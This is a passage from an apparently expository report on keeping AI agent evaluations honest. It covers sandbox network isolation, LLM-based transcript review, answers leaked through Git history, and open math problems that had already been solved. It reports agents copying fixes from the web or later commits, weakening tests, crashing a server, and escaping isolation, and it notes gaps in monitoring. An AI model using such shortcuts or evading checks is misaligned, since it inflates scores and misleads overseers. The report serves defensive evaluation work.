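The loosest control is a blocklist, which denies access to certain addresses and allows the rest of the web. It stops only the copies the evaluator knows about. People repost tests under new names, and some of the copies that Han and colleagues found lacked the canary string, a unique marker that test makers insert so developers can recognise the data and keep it out of training. For a research problem, an evaluator would have to list the preprint, the journal version, the project page, the forum thread, every code repository with the proof, and any blog or lecture that explains it. The evaluator would also have to keep the list current, since new copies may appear at any time.

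Blocking pages that contain the exact question helps keep agents from finding copies of a test, and Han and colleagues recommend checking for such pages alongside several other filters. This helps less with research problems, because a paper can settle a conjecture while stating it in different notation, or prove a more general theorem and mention the conjecture only in a corollary.

An allow-list blocks every address not on it, so an agent can't reach a copy of the solution on an unlisted site, even if the evaluator doesn't know the copy exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, describes its own allow-list system in *Sandbox Network Isolation*. The sandbox has no internet access by default. In strict mode, the evaluator has to name each permitted host exactly, such as pypi.org, the main index of Python packages. A proxy outside the sandbox then normally passes only requests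 that read from those hosts. The evaluator can also limit requests to particular parts of a site, such as one organisation's code repositories.

That option is useful because a single permitted site can hold a lot of material. Docker, which makes sandbox software, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com allows everything on it, including user uploads. If an evaluator allows GitHub so that an agent can download Lean's mathematics library, the agent could also read Formal Conjectures, including its notes on which problems have been solved, and any proofs that people keep on GitHub.

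Evaluators often leave a connection open so that agents can install packages. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that this was the most frequent use of the internet in its evaluations. CAISI had allowed access on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real bugs in open-source software, because agents needed to install each task's packages. But a package index also carries the latest version of the library under repair, and in some transcripts o3 installed that version and read its source code. Allowing access only to the package index would not have prevented this.

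CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. For hacking tests, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had legitimate uses for the web, such as reading documentation and looking up large numbers in FactorDB, a database of known factorisations. Evaluators can often avoid using the live package index by installing packages in the sandbox beforehand, or by serving them from a copy of the index that predates the solution. Proof libraries in mathematics need the same care, because a new release may include the lemma an agent is trying to prove.

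Blocking the web can cut agents off from material that a task refers to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes software-repair tests in which agents had no tool for fetching web pages, so they couldn't open the pages or images linked in some bug reports. The paper considers leakage the greater risk. Evaluators also all have to follow the same policy on web access. CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they were running SWE-bench Verified offline, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which setting to use.

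The strictest arrangement cuts the sandbox off from the network and allows only one connection, from the agent's control software to the model. In METR's system, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all calls to the model, and the sandbox contains neither the model key nor the address of the model gateway. An agent with both might be able to call a model with web access and ask it to search.

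Agents can still reach the web under this arrangement, because some developers run search tools on their own servers. The control software sends the conversation to the developer, whose servers run any search the model requests and return the results with its reply. The sandbox never requests a page, so its network rules can't block the search. METR's restrictions apply to the sandbox, while the trusted program's connection stays open. The evaluator therefore has to turn off provider-side search separately, in the settings of each request or at the gateway, as Yao and colleagues did. Perplexity's agents search by default, and Han and colleagues turned this off by giving them an empty list of permitted sites.

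*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* mentions a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test left their intended isolation and reached Hugging Face. Isolation therefore needs testing too. Before a run, an evaluator can at least check the network rules by trying to open a few outside pages from the sandbox. The evaluator can also ask the model about something published that morning, which may reveal a search tool that was left on.

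Only the gateway arrangement seems strict enough for a closed-book test of research ability. A test with frozen retrieval can use it too, as long as the dated search tool runs outside the sandbox. An allow-list suits tasks that need a few outside services unrelated to the solution. A blocklist is hard to justify for a solved problem, except as a second layer behind another control.

### How CAISI reviewed its transcripts

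Evaluators can use a transcript to check afterwards what an agent fetched. Yao and colleagues matched the logged addresses against a list of known sources, which doesn't show whether the agent used what it found. Reading every transcript would answer more questions, but CAISI had far too many transcripts to read them all.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review of agent transcripts in which language models did most of the reading. Each model received the transcript, the agent's score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count. It returned a confidence from 1 to 10 for each kind of cheating it suspected, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three models reviewed each transcript, and CAISI reported cases where their average confidence was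 at least 5.

Averaging the reviewers' confidence scores reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can hide a case that only one reviewer noticed. If the scores are 9, 2 and 2, the average is about 4.3 and the case drops out.

CAISI began with deliberately suspicious reviewer models, some of which flagged any internet search. Its staff read the flagged passages and tightened the instructions until there were fewer false alarms. They also confirmed by hand every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

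Agents fetched solutions from the web on two of the benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, many with public write-ups. GPT-5 used online solutions to solve challenges in three runs, and o3 did so in one. CAISI found no other model doing this. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, and o3 succeeded twice after reading newer code. NIST puts such cases at 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts, and calls both figures lower bounds.

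These averages include models that never used the shortcut. For o3 alone, the SWE-bench Verified rate is 2/498, or 0.4%. On Cybench, the two models that found solutions online were among the newer and more capable ones, and the newer of the two did so more often. NIST expects the problem may grow as models get better at finding shortcuts, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend.

CAISI's instructions had been part of the problem. The Cybench prompt didn't prohibit looking up solutions. The prompt for another hacking benchmark prohibited looking up further details of a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the affected program's source code and study it. CAISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was allowed. This also reduced false alarms from the reviewer models, which could now compare an agent's actions with a clear rule.

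CAISI suggests discarding runs with violations if they are rare, and scoring them as failures automatically if they are common. Both choices can distort a small benchmark of research problems. Discarding a run loses a problem, and scoring it as a failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the problem alone. A rerun without access avoids both. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the error as

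*G* = *S*_exploit − *S*_intended,

where *S*_exploit is the score with the shortcut and *S*_intended the score on the same task without it. If an agent copies a proof and then fails the rerun, *G* is 1. If it also succeeds in the rerun, *G* is 0, and the copied proof made no difference to the score.

Shao and colleagues used a language model to audit 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They report exploited shortcuts in about two thirds of the transcripts from one science benchmark, Frontier Science. CAISI found lower rates, under 1% on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% on a hacking benchmark where some agents crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The two audits covered different benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues also counted shortcuts that break no rule and involve no web access. *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the comparisons they could make. This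 range describes particular tasks with a working shortcut, so it doesn't estimate how much whole benchmarks overstate ability.

### What transcript checks miss

Having a human confirm each flagged case removes false alarms but doesn't catch the cases that the reviewer models missed, and CAISI acknowledges that there may be some. Wang and colleagues compared their own judge with human annotators on 160 Medbullets questions, and the judge found 83% of the explicit answer leaks that the annotators had found. That figure rests on at most a dozen cases, because the judge flagged only ten in the whole question set.

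To estimate how many cases a reviewer missed, someone has to read transcripts it did not flag. If a person reads *n* of these at random and finds no cheating, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of cheating among all unflagged transcripts is about 3/*n*. After 300 transcripts the limit is 1%, ten times the rate that CAISI reported for SWE-bench Verified. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 transcripts, more than the 2,490 that CAISI had for that benchmark.

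Long research tasks make transcripts even harder to read. *Transect* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, describes one evaluation of AI research skills that produced almost 13 million tokens. It adds that analysing transcripts with language models involves many choices, such as how to define each behaviour, which makes results hard to reproduce. Some systems don't provide a full transcript. For Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues could see only the final answer, summaries and a list of visited pages, so an answer that appeared in a search preview could go unnoticed.

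CAISI's method also needs changing for research problems. Its reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution, partly because a success by another route suggested cheating. In a retrospective evaluation, an answer that closely follows the published proof is often the suspicious one. Even then, the agent may not have copied it, since there may be only one natural proof, and judging that takes a specialist. The log of fetched pages is better evidence of copying than the resemblance between the proofs.

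Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need transcripts to learn how an agent reached its result, but they don't claim that transcripts are enough. Transcripts are most clearly insufficient when a model learned the solution in training, since the forecasting experiments showed that a model can use later knowledge without mentioning it.

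A log can reveal little about this, as one case from Shao and colleagues shows. The agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any input in order. It submitted a published network of 60 comparisons and received full marks, and its log contains no sign that it had searched for a design of its own. The audit counts this as a misleading score, which seems right, because the task description included the fact that the best design was public. The agent probably recalled the network from training, but the evidence for this is the lack of visible work in the log.

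## Answers left in the test files

Even without web access, an agent may find the answer among the files in its sandbox, particularly when the test recreates a past software project. Programmers usually keep a project in Git, a version control system. Each time someone records a change, Git stores a snapshot of all the files, called a commit. Anyone with a copy of the project can list its commits, see what each one changed and return the files to an earlier state.

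An evaluator typically recreates a project as it stood before a bug was fixed by copying the whole project and switching it to the last commit before the fix, called the base commit. Git then changes the visible files back to the old version but keeps the later commits in a hidden folder named `.git`. By default, `git log` lists only the base commit and those that led up to it. But `git log --all` also lists the later commits, and `git show` prints the changes in any of them, including the fix.

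Suppose the base commit dates from 10 March and the fix from 2 April. Every visible file is from 10 March or earlier, but the newest material in the environment, which sets *b* in the dating rule, is from 2 April. The rule requires *b* < *s*, but both dates are 2 April, so the environment fails the rule.

The evidence on this problem comes from software repair evaluations, in which the agent gets a bug report and the project at its base commit, and hidden tests check whether its changes fix the bug. The results are relevant to research tasks built from public code because both start the agent at a point before a change that is already in the public record. For example, a machine-learning team might publish its baseline methods in January and add its new method to the same repository in May. If an evaluator copies the repository in June and sets it to January, the copy still contains the May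 commit. An old version of Formal Conjectures would have the same flaw, because its history would still contain the commits that marked problems as solved.

### Scores before and after cleaning

In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and calls for larger changes than SWE-bench Verified. Each model made five attempts at every task without internet access. The team compared the public test environments with copies that were identical except that the later commits had been deleted. The table shows results for six of the 13 models in the main comparison, as percentages of the 731 tasks.

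| Model | Original | Cleaned | Drop | Solved after opening the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6 | 57.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the first three models clearly lost points. The other ten models' scores changed by about one point or less in either direction, which could be chance, since the scores have a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

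The last column counts only successful runs in which the agent used `git show` on the exact commit with the fix. It misses runs in which the agent found the fix another way, such as by comparing branches or opening a later commit with the same code. This probably explains why Opus 4.6 lost more points than the column shows. GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than the column shows, so it could likely have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

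The paper's summary reports inflation of up to 6.9%, but that figure leaves out the largest case. Gupta and colleagues also tested four open-weight Qwen models, and ran them a second time in the original environments with instructions to read the project's history. The agents had to look up each file's history before editing it, and search all commits for the names in the bug report.

| Model | Original | Original, told to read history | Cleaned |
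|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 64.51 | 43.39 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40 | 66.81 | 49.68 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44 | 55.51 | 47.68 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70 | 48.91 | 45.22 |

Qwen3-Coder Next lost more than 14 points and fell from first to last among the four. Its original score was 13 points above the 44.3% its developer reports, and the paper counts it among the cases where the team's agent software beat the published figure. The cleaned score is close to the developer's, so most of that advantage probably came from leaked fixes.

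Cleaning lowered Qwen3.6 27B's score by less than two points, but with the instructions the model scored 17 points above its cleaned result. A small drop may mean only that a model didn't look at the history, and a different prompt could expose the leak. Some of the 17 points may come from legitimate help, since the instructions also directed agents to earlier commits. Running the same instructions in the cleaned environments would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such run.

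*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same flaw in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repair tasks in several programming languages. The code that built the task environments removed later commits from Python projects. For projects in other languages, it removed only the link to the online copy, which left every commit on disk. Task descriptions could include the number of the change request that fixed the bug, and an agent could search the commit history for that number.

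The team ran eight models with the same agent software before and after cleaning. No model's score rose. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each model had only one run per setting, and two points is six tasks, so the smallest of these drops is weak evidence on its own. The eight results together are stronger evidence, because if cleaning had no effect and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that none would rise would be 1 in 256, ignoring ties.

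### Cursor's audit

In 2026, the company Cursor audited agents that could use both the project history and the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how a model reviewed 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditing model was given the problem and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

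Cursor then closed both routes and reran the tests. The table gives scores in per cent. For Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, the article reports only the size of the drop.

| Benchmark | Model | Open | Closed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
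| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.55 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |

The 63% is much larger than the error in the score. If 63% of the successes came from retrieved fixes, they account for 0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55% of all tasks. Closing both routes cost 14.1 points, so the agent apparently could still solve about

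(55 − 14) / 55 ≈ 75%

of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer. This assumes that closing the routes had little effect on the other tasks. The figure would be much lower on research problems that agents can rarely solve alone.

Leakage can also exaggerate progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with both routes open and by 6 with both closed. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among the 18 configurations Cursor compared.

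Cursor closed off the web and the project history together, so the history's contribution can't be determined from its scores. Agents used the history in 9% of runs, but more might have done so if only the web had been closed, because an agent that had already found the fix online had little reason to search the history. The closed setting also removed legitimate help, including earlier commits and online documentation, which may explain part of the drop. Agents could still download packages, which is how o3 read newer code in CAISI's tests, so some leakage may have remained.

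The result for Opus 4.6 conflicts with the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, in which the same model lost almost 7 points on SWE-bench Pro when only the later history was removed. The two teams used different agent software and prompts. Jain notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that attempts to find the fix increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. This weakens the article's claim that newer models retrieve fixes far more often than older ones. The claim fits the Claude models in Cursor's tests, but the article says that GPT models show no such increase.

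Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding model, Composer, and the article recommends Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses code that isn't public. The finding that public benchmarks leak supports that recommendation. However, Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result Cursor had no obvious reason to invent. The drops are also more reliable than the 63% figure, because they come from test scores, while the 63% comes from an auditor whose error rate the article doesn't give.

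### Repairing the environment

Cursor's repair of the project history has three steps:

1. Delete the .git folder before the agent starts.
2. Start a new history with a single commit that contains the files as they stood at the base commit.
3. Restore the original history only for scoring, after the agent has finished, so that the hidden tests run as usual.

The third step matters because some projects use their Git history during builds or tests, for example to determine the version number. The agent works without the original history, so an evaluator should check that the project still builds without it. Otherwise, a lower score may reflect a broken environment.

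Less thorough repairs can fail. Removing the link to the online copy didn't help in SWE-bench Multilingual. Deleting the names of later branches and tags isn't enough either, because Git keeps the commits until someone clears them out, and an agent that learns a commit's identifier can still open it. A fresh history with a single commit avoids this problem and is easy to check, since a search of all commits should return only that one.

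But a fresh history also removes everything from before the base commit, and programmers read earlier commits to find out when a bug appeared or why someone wrote a line the way they did. Gupta et al. and Zheng et al. therefore removed only the later commits. This preserves more of the real task, but an evaluator has to make sure that the later commits can't still be reached through a branch, tag or leftover record.

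Cleaning the history doesn't remove later information from the rest of the environment. Jain describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system. The environment dated from after the fix, so the installed copy was newer than the code under repair and worked correctly. The agent concluded that the developers had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

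The agent learned from the installed program only that a solution existed, but that was enough to change its approach. Other installed packages could contain the fix itself. The evaluator should therefore compare the date of every installed package and built program with the solution date, and look for downloaded archives and compiled files left over from the setup.

The problem files need checking as well. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes an early version of its test in which the agent could read a folder meant partly for the grader. The folder held build instructions that the agent needed, but also the official fix and the hidden tests. On a bug in the PHP programming language, the agent's first six actions all involved this folder, and its code changes were textually identical to the official fix. Le and colleagues now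 keep the agent's files and the grader's in separate locations and run the agent without administrator rights.

Le and colleagues' configuration file also contained the identifier of the commit with the fix and the address of the bug report. Even if the fix had not been in the file, an agent with access to the full project history or the web could have used these details to find it. Evaluators should remove such identifiers before the test starts, just as Yao and colleagues removed hints from their mathematical statements.

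Evaluators can still be using old copies of a benchmark after it has been repaired. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed later commits from their environments, with further cleanup in early 2026, but Cursor had downloaded its copies before the repair. A benchmark's name therefore isn't enough to establish that a score is free of leaked solutions. The evaluator has to report which build of the environment the agent used, and could test that build by telling an agent to search the history, as Gupta and colleagues did. If the score rises sharply, someone should read what the agent found.

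### Earlier and later commits

If an evaluator leaves earlier commits in place, or nobody cleaned the environment, a reviewer reading the transcripts has to distinguish ordinary use of the commit history from a leak, even though the commands look almost the same. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) set out rules for making this distinction in *FrogNano*, a report on a small coding model from Microsoft Research, and gave the rules to language models that reviewed the agent's runs on SWE-bench Verified.

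| What the agent read | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A commit dated before the base commit | Past; the rules treat this as the strongest single sign |
| A commit that plain `git log` lists | Past, because it led up to the base commit |
| A file as it stood just before a given commit | Past; programmers do this to recover code from before a bug appeared |
| A file as it stands in the base commit | Nothing hidden, since the agent already has it |
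| A comparison of two releases, neither newer than the base version | Past |
| A commit that added the lines the fix later removes | Past |
| A commit from after the base commit that cites the same issue and changes the same files as the fix | Future; a leak |

An agent counts as having copied the fix only if it read the fix through a channel that was meant to be closed and its own changes reflect what it read. Similar code alone isn't enough, because a programmer may reasonably copy a pattern from elsewhere in the project. The rules are stricter for hidden tests, where obtaining them counts as a violation even if the agent never uses them.

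One run on Django, a web framework, includes both kinds of reading. The task was to repair the bug behind change request 14122. The agent first opened an old commit whose message cites issue 14357. Plain `git log` listed this commit, so it was part of the project's past and the agent was free to read it. A reviewer might think the commit came later because 14357 is higher than 14122, but Django's commit messages use numbers from a separate bug tracker. Later in the run, the agent clearly used a leaked solution. It downloaded change request 14122 from GitHub, which gave it both the official fix and its tests, then submitted the same code and passed.

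Relying on dates can cause errors. Git normally shows the date a commit was written, and a developer may write a fix on a separate branch weeks before it joins the main project. If the base commit was made between those two moments, the fix has the earlier date and would look like part of the base commit's history. The rule about reading a file just before a given commit can also fail, because that commit may itself come long after the fix. Checking whether a commit is an ancestor of the base commit avoids both mistakes, and a program can do it.

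Automatic searches for suspicious commands flagged 546 of FrogNano's 2,499 runs, but the reviewer models confirmed only 31 as attempts to cheat. Most of the 31 involved weakening tests, not reading later commits. The low share shows that a simple search often flags normal debugging. The exact count is uncertain because 31 of 2,499 runs is 1.2%, but the paper elsewhere gives the rate of attempts as 2.5% or 3.07%. The paper also says no attempt succeeded, but presents the Django run as a confirmed, effective case.

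Le and colleagues describe a case that such rules don't settle so easily. It involved a bug in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug report, an earlier bug, number 56, had come back. In a version of the test that kept the full history, the agent searched for that number, found a commit containing the same change as the official fix, and copied the change almost line for line. The commit apparently repaired the original bug, so the FrogNano rules would allow the agent to read it. Le and colleagues class the copying as leakage, although they accept that a developer would have done the same.

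The rules seem right here, because anyone who faced the bug when it returned had access to the earlier repair. But the result is weak evidence of whether the agent could have found the repair without an example to follow. To find out, an evaluator can remove the later commits and run the test twice, once with the earlier history and once with a single commit.

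## Problems listed as open that were already solved

The dating rule requires a solution date *s*. A problem listed as open has none, so the evaluator normally assumes that no solution exists. If the list is wrong, none of the controls described so far will help. Suppose a 1961 paper settled the problem. The paper is older than every training cutoff, so any model may have learned it. A search tool frozen at 2025 returns it like any other background paper, and a transcript reviewer has no reason to object when an agent opens it. The agent then gets credit for solving an open problem, although it only found or remembered an old answer.

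### What "open" means on the Erdős Problems site

The best-documented cases come from Erdős Problems, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he started it in 2023, mainly for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which of Erdős's problems people had solved. He began with a couple of hundred problems. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 in a snapshot from 17 October 2026, with 576 resolved and 645 open or unresolved.

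A disclaimer under each open problem says that the label reflects the site owner's current belief and that he may not know of a paper that solves the problem. It asks readers to search the literature before putting much effort into it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke write that, in practice, the label means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Such a search can easily miss a solution. Problem 490 came up at an informal meeting of graduate students as a beautiful problem before Sawhney found a 1976 paper that solves it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify which of over a thousand problems it addresses.

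Which problems count as open depends on how an evaluator selects them. Huschenbeth (2026) points out in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the site's data file has separate labels, such as "verifiable" and "falsifiable", which the website displays in the same colour as "open". Wrong labels are probably rarer among famous problems, such as those Bloom picked from the site for Epoch AI's benchmark, because more specialists follow the literature on them.

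### The announcement of October 2025

In October 2025, Sawhney noticed that Problem 339 looked too approachable to be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He then contacted Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, and they ran GPT-5 on every problem the site listed as open. They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search for a solution even though the problem was labeled open.

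eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the order of the posts that followed. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Sellke's wording described the website, but Weil's described the state of mathematics.

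Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the episode embarrassing. OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, and the original post was gone by 20 October. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers involved, knew what the model had done but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

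In November, OpenAI's paper described the same ten results as the product of literature search and explained why people had missed some of the solutions. Erdős and a co-author had posed Problem 339 in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, too many for a person to sort through quickly. A 1984 paper settles Problem 515 by proving a more general theorem, but mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. An evaluator who searched for the wording of Problem 515 or Problem 1043 would probably have found nothing.

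### Google DeepMind's test of 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran their agent on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent's checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them working outside their own fields, narrowed these to 27 for specialists to examine closely. The table shows the final counts.

| Result | Answers |
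|---|---|
| Passed by the agent's checker | 212 |
| Clearly right or wrong, according to the human graders | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

Most of the 50 answers that were technically correct but did not answer the intended question relied on an ambiguous or faulty problem statement. The wording of Problem 75, for example, followed one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated his own question there. A formal proof would not have revealed the error, because a proof checker only checks the proof against the statement it is given.

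Feng and colleagues found it harder to establish whether a solution was already in the literature than to check the proofs. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five in the first version of their paper, from January 2026, and then to four in a revision dated 5 February, which moved Problem 935 to the group with earlier solutions. None of these changes came from an error in a proof. An evaluator who had checked only correctness would have reported 13 solved open problems instead of four.

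The team acknowledges that even these four results may not all be new. None would make a research paper on its own, and the team finds it plausible that people had worked out the same results years ago without bothering to publish them, in which case no literature search could find them.

A problem can also stay on the list because the person who posed it overlooked the answer. The answer to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with a co-author in 1977, before he posed the question. Feng's agent had already found this when the problem briefly attracted attention on social media as a success for GPT-5.2 Pro.

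### Known arguments without a citation

Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for cases where a model reproduces something it learned in training without naming the source. They consider Problem 1089 a very likely example. The answer is in a remark in a 1981 paper. The log has no record of the agent opening that paper, but it contains repeated references to the sequel, which has almost the same title and authors.

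In a case from OpenAI's paper, two specialists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 an unpublished question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, one of which cited an online answer that didn't exist, the model proved that the quantity they wanted was at least *n*/2, rounded down. The researchers found a construction that matched this bound and believed they had an exact solution. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper.

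An evaluator could use a new conversation of this kind as a check, asking the model about the problem without showing it the agent's proof. If the model names an earlier solution with search turned off, it very likely learned of that solution in training. The check is inconclusive if the model names none, because in the first conversation it produced the proof without naming the source.

### Tao's cautions

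Terence Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises his warnings there. Literature reviews are often incomplete, and several times people have announced an AI solution before someone found an earlier one in print. The problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem on record for 50 years may therefore have had very little attention.

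Tao also warns that people rarely report failures, so the success rate can't be calculated from announced successes. In a public log of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, one to two per cent succeeded, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. At that rate, someone who tried 700 problems and announced only the successes would announce 7 to 14. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all their attempts. Their four apparently new answers amount to about 0.6% of the 700 problems.

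### Checking status before and after a test

These cases suggest a procedure with five steps, two before the test and three after a success.

1. A specialist reads the paper that posed the problem, confirms that the test states the intended question, and searches for solutions. The search should cover more general theorems and work in neighbouring fields, since the papers that settle a problem may not mention it.
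2. A separate AI system searches the live web for a solution, with a warning that the "open" label may be wrong. A system from a different developer is less likely to overlook the same papers as the agent under test. Bloom, Tao and others now post unsuccessful searches on the problem pages, which Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.
3. After the agent succeeds, both searches are repeated using its proof. The proof provides search terms that nobody had before, such as a lemma or an unusual construction. For Problem 1089, a checker could have started from the sequel named in the log.
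4. A specialist compares the proof with the nearest known one, including proofs of related problems.
5. The evaluator keeps a dated record of the exact statement, the label at the time, who searched with which tools, and the closest earlier result. If someone later finds a solution, the evaluator changes the classification and keeps the old entry.

*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of AI attempts, has separate labels for answers that reproduce a known result and answers that reviewers have accepted as correct, which makes it a useful model for this record. The record also needs its own date because public registers can be out of date. The survey *From Solvers to Research* used Tao's wiki as it stood on 4 September 2026, when the wiki's latest data were from 30 June.

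Repeating the search after a success is important because success makes an earlier solution more likely. Let *p* be the share of problems under consideration that somebody has already solved, and *d* the share of existing solutions that a search finds. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If one in ten problems on an open list has already been solved, and the search finds 80% of existing solutions, then a problem that passes the search still has about a 2% chance of having been solved before the test. One in ten is plausible for the Erdős list, since the site listed 700 problems as open in December 2025, and most of the roughly 100 problems that AI tools helped to mark as solved were resolved by finding existing solutions in the literature.

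The risk is much higher for problems an agent has solved. In Feng and colleagues' study, the agent worked out eight of its 13 answers itself, and four of those eight were already in the literature. With *p* = 0.5, the same search leaves a risk of about 17%. To bring the risk back down to 2%, the search would have to find roughly 98% of existing solutions. Eight answers are too few for a precise estimate, but a search good enough for choosing problems may be far too weak to support a claim of discovery. Yao and colleagues found the old answer to their group-theory problem only on a second check.

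### When the agent's proof is different

If someone finds an earlier solution after a test, the agent's developer may object that the agent used a different method and so must have discovered the result independently. The best example is Problem 281, for which Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro. Tao called this perhaps the least ambiguous case of an AI system solving an open problem, and judged the proof "rather different" from earlier ones that might have influenced it. A solution later turned up in the existing literature, although Feng and colleagues confirm that the AI proof is different.

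A proof that differs from the published one is good evidence that the model did not copy that solution, and it supports a claim that the model can construct a proof. The difference doesn't show whether the problem was open. The model could also have learned from the published solution that the statement is true, then proved it another way.

A proof can differ from every known solution to its own problem and still closely follow a published argument. Adapting a known argument to a new problem is a weaker achievement than finding the argument. Feng and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs for Problems 401, 728 and 729 appear to draw on earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Kevin Barreto, a member of Feng's group, helped obtain the proofs, so he had no obvious motive to play down their originality.

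An experiment by Bubeck provides better evidence of independent work. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a 2025 paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function in repeated steps. The paper is about which step sizes guarantee that the function's successive values trace a convex curve. Its first version proved that sizes up to 1/*L* do, where *L* limits how fast the function's slope can change, and that sizes above 1.75/*L* do not. The second version proved that the guarantee holds for all sizes up to 1.75/*L*. GPT-5 Pro gave a correct proof for sizes up to 1.5/*L*, quite different from the one in the second version. Bubeck found no web searches in its log.

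The weaker result is better evidence than the difference in method that the model had not learned the second version, because otherwise it would probably have given the full 1.75/*L*. Bubeck adds that OpenAI's internal models later derived the full result without seeing the first version. That claim is harder to assess, since the models' answer matches the published one and the paper doesn't include their proof.

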